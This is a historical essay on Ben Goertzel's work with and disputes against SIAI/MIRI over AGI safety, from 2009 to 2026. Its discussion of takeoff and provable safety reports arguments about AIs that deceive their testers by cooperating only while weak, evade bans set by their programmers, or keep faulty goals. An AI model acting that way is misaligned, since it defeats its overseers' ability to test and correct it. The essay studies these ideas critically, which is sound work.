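In his 2010 post, Goertzel said he took the title of director when SIAI was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he never directed any other research there. He said he was fine with other people running the rest. Occasional discussions about working in a more unified way came to nothing, which he thought was ordinary for a small, start-up-type organization.

He may be remembering the beginning as simpler than it was, since he had probably held the title for months before SIAI made its first payments for OpenCog. He may at first have expected the job to involve running the research programme, but by his account he never got to do so.

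Goertzel also kept using his SIAI title after the support ended, including in his messages about the 2009 Summer of Code. In October 2009 he spoke at the Singularity Summit in New York on paths to beneficial AGI, including virtual pets and robot children. SIAI's list of that year's papers and talks, reproduced in *SIAI*, calls him "SIAI Director of Research". A speaker list for the event, *Singularity Summit 2009*, gives his affiliation as Novamente but lists Vassar and Salamon under the Singularity Institute. He had both jobs and could have given either, so the difference may not mean anything, but it would fit a title that no longer involved much work.

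In January 2010 people on LessWrong were still discussing Goertzel as SIAI's research director. By 29 October 2010 he was writing about the title in the past tense, so he gave it up between those dates. He presented this as his own decision, saying that after "a bit of delay" he concluded that it made no sense to be Director of Research when he was not directing any of SIAI's research. If SIAI lost interest in OpenCog soon after Vassar arrived, the delay lasted about a year or more. Goertzel stayed on as an adviser, which he said was going great, and served with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, another futurist organization. He and SIAI seem to have parted on good terms.

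### Why SIAI had backed him

The January discussion began when Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, came across Goertzel's account of trying to build an AGI at Webmind. Dai had always been puzzled that SIAI had made Goertzel its research director, and the article puzzled him more. He knew of no sign that Goertzel had since changed his mind about safety, as Yudkowsky had. He then learned that Goertzel was helping his friend Hugo de Garis build an AI at Xiamen University with a grant from the Chinese government. Dai asked how SIAI could persuade anyone else to stop building an AGI when its own research director was helping to build one.

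Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel each thought the other "mostly harmless". This is consistent with his 2005 warning, which was about what would happen if Novamente succeeded. If he expected Goertzel to fail, he could work alongside him without much fear. But the reply does not answer Dai's question. SIAI was asking other researchers to take the danger of their work seriously, and they could reasonably conclude from its choice of director that it did not take the danger very seriously itself. A low chance of success also does not explain why a small charity should pay for the attempt.

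Yudkowsky had already hinted at a different reason in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, an essay from a series he completed in April 2009. He argued that the reasons people give for rejecting an idea are often not the real ones, and used SIAI as an example. By his account, people had said they would not support an organization that wrote no code, so SIAI had OpenCog. They had also complained that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so SIAI installed "Professor Ben Goertzel" as Director of Research. Nothing changed in either case. The support of famous people such as Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil did seem to help.

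The passage suggests that SIAI backed Goertzel at least partly to look more credible. Yudkowsky was candid to write this while Goertzel still held the post. But he was choosing examples to make a point about arguments, and he was not the executive director who had made the arrangement. Emerson had given supporters another reason in 2008, that researchers needed shared software for building beneficial AGI. Both reasons could be true.

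In a later online argument, someone writing on SIAI's behalf played down the connection much further. This person wrote that Goertzel had never received a salary from SIAI and had long opposed its ideas, and that the only connection was that Emerson had once thought it a good idea to fund one of his projects. Another participant quoted Yudkowsky's remark about credibility and pointed out that making such a man Director of Research was bound to confuse people. The first writer was then willing to call it a mistake on Emerson's part.

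The point about salary may well be right, as Goertzel never claimed to have had one. But Emerson was not solely responsible for Goertzel's title. Emerson left in early 2009, and SIAI under Vassar still called Goertzel its Director of Research when it listed his talk at that October's Summit.

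## The dispute over building AGI before proving it safe, 2010 to 2026

In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel described his work on OpenCog on his blog, and readers influenced by SIAI left many comments hoping it would fail. One told him that building an AGI without being 100% sure of its safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. He replied on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was his name for the view that building toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design will probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI might do so, but rejected the claim that it probably would, because he had not found a clear argument for it anywhere.

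Goertzel put the argument together himself from four claims he had often heard around SIAI. The first was that most possible minds would not care about people. The second was that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into something that has no respect for ours. The third was that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level. The fourth was that a hard takeoff from anything but a provably safe design will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted all four claims, but he did not accept them all.

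### Random minds and fragile values

He found the first claim reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one participant went further and argued that a very intelligent AI would need empathy, because without it the AI would miss endless chances to cooperate. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Critics answered that the principle only compares trading with people to leaving them alone, while a powerful AI could also take people apart and build something more useful from the material. They were right, because the gains from trade would give an AI no reason to spare people if it could gain more by using them as raw material.

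Goertzel's better answer was that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, then raise it carefully. He described giving this reply to SIAI's Anna Salamon in 2010, when she spoke to a class he was teaching at Rutgers University. By his account, she then retreated to saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

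Goertzel told this story in early 2012 to Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, in a written exchange published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser did not defend the argument from random minds. He said he sympathized with Goertzel's frustration, if Goertzel remembered these conversations correctly. He also said that the Scary Idea was a common view at SIAI, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. This was a large concession, because SIAI's supporters were telling Goertzel that the institute had proved the point.

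The argument that human values are fragile does not depend on assuming that an AGI would have a random mind. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust because they had changed over the centuries and already took many forms. But every society that changed its values consisted of human beings with much the same needs and emotions, so this history is weak evidence about a machine that has neither. A LessWrong commenter also thought Goertzel had misunderstood the worry. The commenter saw the main danger as programmers failing to write a roughly human set of values in the first place, because they underestimated how complicated it was, rather than such values drifting later.

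Goertzel agreed that human values were complicated. He wrote that people know their values mostly through practice and empathy, not as statements they could write down. He concluded that an AGI should learn values by living among people. That is a reasonable way to teach them, but it leaves the people teaching the AGI unable to check what it has learned.

### Takeoff and untested software

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't say how likely it was. He considered it very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual, which would give people time to understand the system.

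He had no strong opinion on whether an unproven AGI would turn out badly after a takeoff. He thought this would depend on features that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems. His critics on LessWrong compared such an AGI to untested software, which nearly always has bugs in the situations the programmers didn't test. They would expect bugs in the part that keeps people alive, too, if no one had tested it. Someone suggested that the AGI could repair its own bugs. The reply was that an AGI with a mistake in its goals would not try to fix it, because nothing would be wrong by the standard of those goals.

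The comparison is a reason to think mistakes are likely, but not that they would be fatal, because programmers routinely ship flawed software and correct it later. A flaw in an AGI's goals becomes fatal if the AGI gains power faster than people can correct the flaw, so much of the fourth claim depends on the third.

### Would a clever machine keep a stupid goal?

Goertzel's example of a stupid goal was reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He doubted that a superintelligence would keep such a goal, because real minds are not driven wholly by explicit goals and tend to change as they deal with the world. Muehlhauser asked why the machine would ever give the goal up. If it judged the change by its existing goal, it would consider a future with fewer Mickey Mouses worse.

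In April they turned to a paper by Nick Bostrom, whose "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) disagreed about whether the thesis mattered. Goertzel said it might be true in principle, but the important question was which combinations were likely in practice. He proposed an "interdependency thesis", which holds that in the real world a mind's intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have.

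Bostrom had also argued, much as Omohundro had in 2008, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, whatever their final goals. Goertzel accepted that these aims would be useful, but thought agents would adopt them only if something like natural selection had shaped the agents. Muehlhauser replied that planning was enough, because an intelligent system works out which steps lead to its goal and takes them. If its programmers forbid some of those steps, he argued, it has a reason to find a way around the ban.

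Muehlhauser was right about this. Someone who wants to open a bakery starts saving money without any process having selected bakers for thrift. But the argument does not settle which final goals engineers will give their machines, or how strongly the machines will pursue them. Neither man had evidence on either question in 2012. Goertzel said that he had no rigorous argument for his view, and that SIAI, which paid people to think about such things full-time, had not produced one either.

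### Provable safety and GOLEM

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI, for three reasons. A proof about a physical machine depends on physics, and physicists have revised their theories before. A proof also needs a precise goal, and nobody knew how to define "safe" or "friendly" mathematically. Finally, an AGI with limited computing power would have to rely on methods whose results are partly unpredictable. The first reason has the same weakness as Hibbard's 2008 objection. The other two are much stronger, and Yudkowsky had himself admitted that he did not know how to specify the goal.

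Yet Goertzel (2010) had tried to design such a system on his blog that March. He sketched a program with a fixed part that judges how well everything else serves the program's goals, one of which is to preserve this overall arrangement. He thought one could very likely prove that the program would keep its structure as it improved, if the judging part worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He did not have time to attempt the proof.

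Goertzel developed a similar idea into GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture. In outline, one component scores possible futures against the original goal, and another searches for possible replacements for the programs now running. The system estimates what each candidate would lead to and installs it only if that would serve the original goal better. The published version, *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014), argues informally that such a system could become far more intelligent without losing its initial goals, whatever AGI design it was wrapped around.

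GOLEM was supposed to show that an AI could, in principle, keep stable goals while radically improving itself. To judge each rewrite, the system has to predict how a cleverer version of itself would act across many possible futures, and Goertzel said this took far too much computing power to be practical. He still considered GOLEM closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI had published. Perhaps it was, but it preserves whatever goal it starts with, including a badly written one.

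### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel proposed instead to build early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids. Researchers would study these systems' ethical behavior as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", a machine somewhat cleverer than people that would watch over the world and prevent disasters.

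The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky had a related doubt about SIAI's approach. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), he suggested to Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who supported SIAI, that people working with computers would understand intelligence better long before a computer alone surpassed them at understanding it. Their new tools might then make SIAI's early theory irrelevant. This is a good reason to expect useful lessons from early systems, provided researchers have time to learn them.

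Yudkowsky had made the main objection years before, with his story of a selfish AI that cooperates only while it is weak. It would be especially bad to build an AI Nanny that passed its tests this way. Muehlhauser and Salamon raised another concern, that the Nanny's builders would probably first have to solve the problem of keeping an AI's goals stable as it rewrites itself. Goertzel thought a moderately superhuman machine would not have to rewrite itself so radically.

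Goertzel set out the practical side of his plan in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), written with Joel Pitt, whom SIAI had once paid to work on OpenCog. They looked for ways to make a friendly AGI more likely, having given up on guaranteeing one. One was to teach an AGI ethics in stages, as parents teach a child, through shared experience as well as instruction. It would start with simple situations and face harder questions as its understanding grew. Another was to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved so that they had a chance to notice a change for the worse. They also proposed raising a community of AGIs that support one another, so that no single system's mistakes would determine the outcome.

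They argued, much as Hibbard did, that openness would let outsiders look for flaws and make it harder for a small group to decide the future for everyone else. But openness worked against their advice to go slowly, because they could not make anyone who downloaded the code follow that advice.

The ninth proposal was to build advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Goertzel and Pitt feared that if careful people waited, computers would become so powerful that groups with little interest in ethics could reach AGI by brute force. Someone in the LessWrong discussion had raised the same worry more generally, arguing that too little rigour ensures disaster but too much ensures that a less rigorous project finishes first.

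### The cost of delay and the burden of proof

Goertzel felt strongly that waiting did harm, because people were dying every day of diseases that an AGI might cure. He joked that those who held AGI back over speculative fears were killing his grandma.

Suppose that AGI would end all death on the day it arrived, which is generous to his side. About 150,000 people died each day, so a year's delay would result in roughly 55 million deaths, or 0.8% of the approximately 6.9 billion people alive in 2010. The delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Counting future generations would further strengthen the case for waiting.

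The case for delaying AGI holds only if delay makes the world safer. Goertzel believed that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other technologies might destroy humanity before AGI was built, and that AGI could help prevent this. If he was right, or if delay only let someone careless build AGI first, waiting could raise the risk.

Each side also thought the other had the burden of proof. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that in a democracy a rough intuition is enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's project takes a watertight argument or a great deal of hysteria. This was a fair description of politics but a poor rule for deciding what is safe, because the people who would bear the risk had not agreed to the project. Commenters on the exchange pointed out that Goertzel also needed to support his own claim that intelligence would make some goals unlikely.

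He had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it well, but he admitted he could fully argue only that this seemed plausible. He promised to stop if anyone gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity.

### OpenCog becomes Hyperon

In January 2012 Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented about half of the OpenCog design. By then he had moved to Hong Kong, where a government innovation fund and Hong Kong Polytechnic University supported work on using OpenCog to control video game characters. He later became chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which made the humanoid robot Sophia. Sophia made Goertzel's work much better known, but it relied heavily on scripts in public appearances, so its fame is not evidence that OpenCog worked.

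In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, which set out to run AI programs on a network that no single company controls. It raised $36 million that December by selling its own cryptocurrency, far more than SIAI could have given him. SingularityNET later joined with other blockchain projects in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance.

The money helped pay for a new version of OpenCog, called Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a mostly from-scratch rewrite that keeps similar principles. Co-author Andre Luiz de Senna is probably the same Senna who checked in OpenCog's first code in 2008. Hyperon still has an AtomSpace, and its programmers write in a new language called MeTTa, which makes it easy for a program to inspect and change itself. When the ASI Alliance announced the framework's release, Goertzel said that the AtomSpace and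 MeTTa were now extremely fast but that work remained.

In 2026 Ben Goertzel said his team had spent three years making Hyperon run at scale and was moving about two decades of AGI prototypes onto it. Eighteen years after its launch, the project had produced good tools and many experiments but had not built AGI.

Today's leading AI systems are built around large neural networks, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and they owe little or nothing to OpenCog's design. The companies behind them had vastly more money and computing power than OpenCog, so their success is not a fair test of Goertzel's ideas. It does count against his and Pitt's hope that careful open-source developers could reach AGI first. Hyperon's builders now also use large language models as one component among several.

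### MIRI turns to governance

SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and concentrated on the theory that Yudkowsky had wanted since 2005. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an early obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which considers an AI that acts only after proving that the action serves its goal. To approve a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms, the AI must be able to trust that whatever those axioms prove is true.

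By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system of axioms can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. In the simplest version of the problem, the AI can therefore trust only a successor with weaker axioms than its own, so the axioms weaken with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions but no fully satisfying one.

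Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought similar worries to a much wider public. Goertzel reviewed it the next year and wrote that nearly all its main ideas were already in Yudkowsky's writing, often put more bluntly. He thought both men's arguments for danger had some logical basis but were exaggerated. He also objected to treating intelligence as the pursuit of rewards, and preferred to see a mind as something that organizes itself and outgrows its earlier aims.

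While MIRI worked on theory, companies built the neural networks. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the largest training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time unless governments stopped the race to build AGI. MIRI, which had once helped to fund OpenCog, was now campaigning for an international ban on building AGI.

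Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, covers superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Taken literally, it does not cover every design, so it leaves open whether a system like Hyperon would be any safer. MIRI's older objection to Goertzel's approach, that nobody had proved where its goals would lead, would still apply.

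The book partly answered Goertzel's 2010 complaint that SIAI had never written its argument down. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called the book the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, but they too complained that people who feared AI shared no single argument to answer.

### Both sides since 2025

Goertzel replied to the book in an online essay, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He repeated that nobody was choosing minds at random and that saying AGI "might kill everyone" was very different from saying it "will". As evidence that intelligence and good values go together, he added that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that developers can shape how language models behave by training them.

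Neither piece of evidence is very strong. Mammals evolved to care for their young and often live in groups, so their compassion may come from that history rather than from intelligence. One of his LessWrong critics made much the same point in 2010, accepting that social animals might need empathy but seeing no reason to expect it in an engineered mind. The evidence from language models is useful because it shows that people can influence a fairly capable AI's behaviour. But if training can push a model toward good behaviour, it can presumably push it toward bad behaviour too, which suggests that intelligence alone does not determine how a model behaves.

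Goertzel wrote in the same essay that larger language models alone would not become AGI. By September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was saying that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. In one test, an AI has to work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning from step to step.

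By 2026, Goertzel's own forecasts left very little time for his 2010 plan, in which researchers would study early AGIs, build a theory and let humanity choose the next step. In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he expected human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities within the following six to twelve months. He also no longer expected humanity to choose, and called a rational, democratic world government that steers AGI a pleasant idea for science fiction. He thought the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence would be the most dangerous.

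Goertzel had meanwhile spent years on the problem Yudkowsky had posed in 2005, how an AI can keep a chosen property each time it rewrites itself. In *Approximate Goal Preservation* (2020), he tentatively concluded that extremely powerful AGIs might keep their goals roughly intact, but he knew of no reason to think that human-like goals, the likely starting point, would not drift radically. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he looked for designs that preserve what matters most while everything else changes.

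By the time he met Shapira, he had convinced himself mathematically that a compassionate superintelligence of the right design would probably stay compassionate. He had not managed to show this for a system only just at human level, the stage he feared most. He also could not convince himself that an AGI that began with bad values would end up with good ones.

Even so, when Shapira asked whether he would slow AI progress down or make every group twice as fast, he chose to speed it up. He believed his team would reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, so it would still win if everyone went faster. This reasoning works only if he is right that his team is ahead. The leaders of any other project could use the same reasoning, and if several did, everyone would have less time to make their systems safe.

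Goertzel's team was already testing a small version of his plan. OmegaClaw is an experimental assistant that combines a language model with OpenCog-style memory and reasoning, and it can rewrite its own code while talking to a user. It sometimes misunderstood what people wanted, and occasionally made changes to its code that stopped it from working. The developers then had it copy itself and try each change on the copy first. They had not yet added the compassionate goal system that Goertzel was counting on. He expected to add it by the end of the summer of 2026 and start alignment experiments in the autumn.
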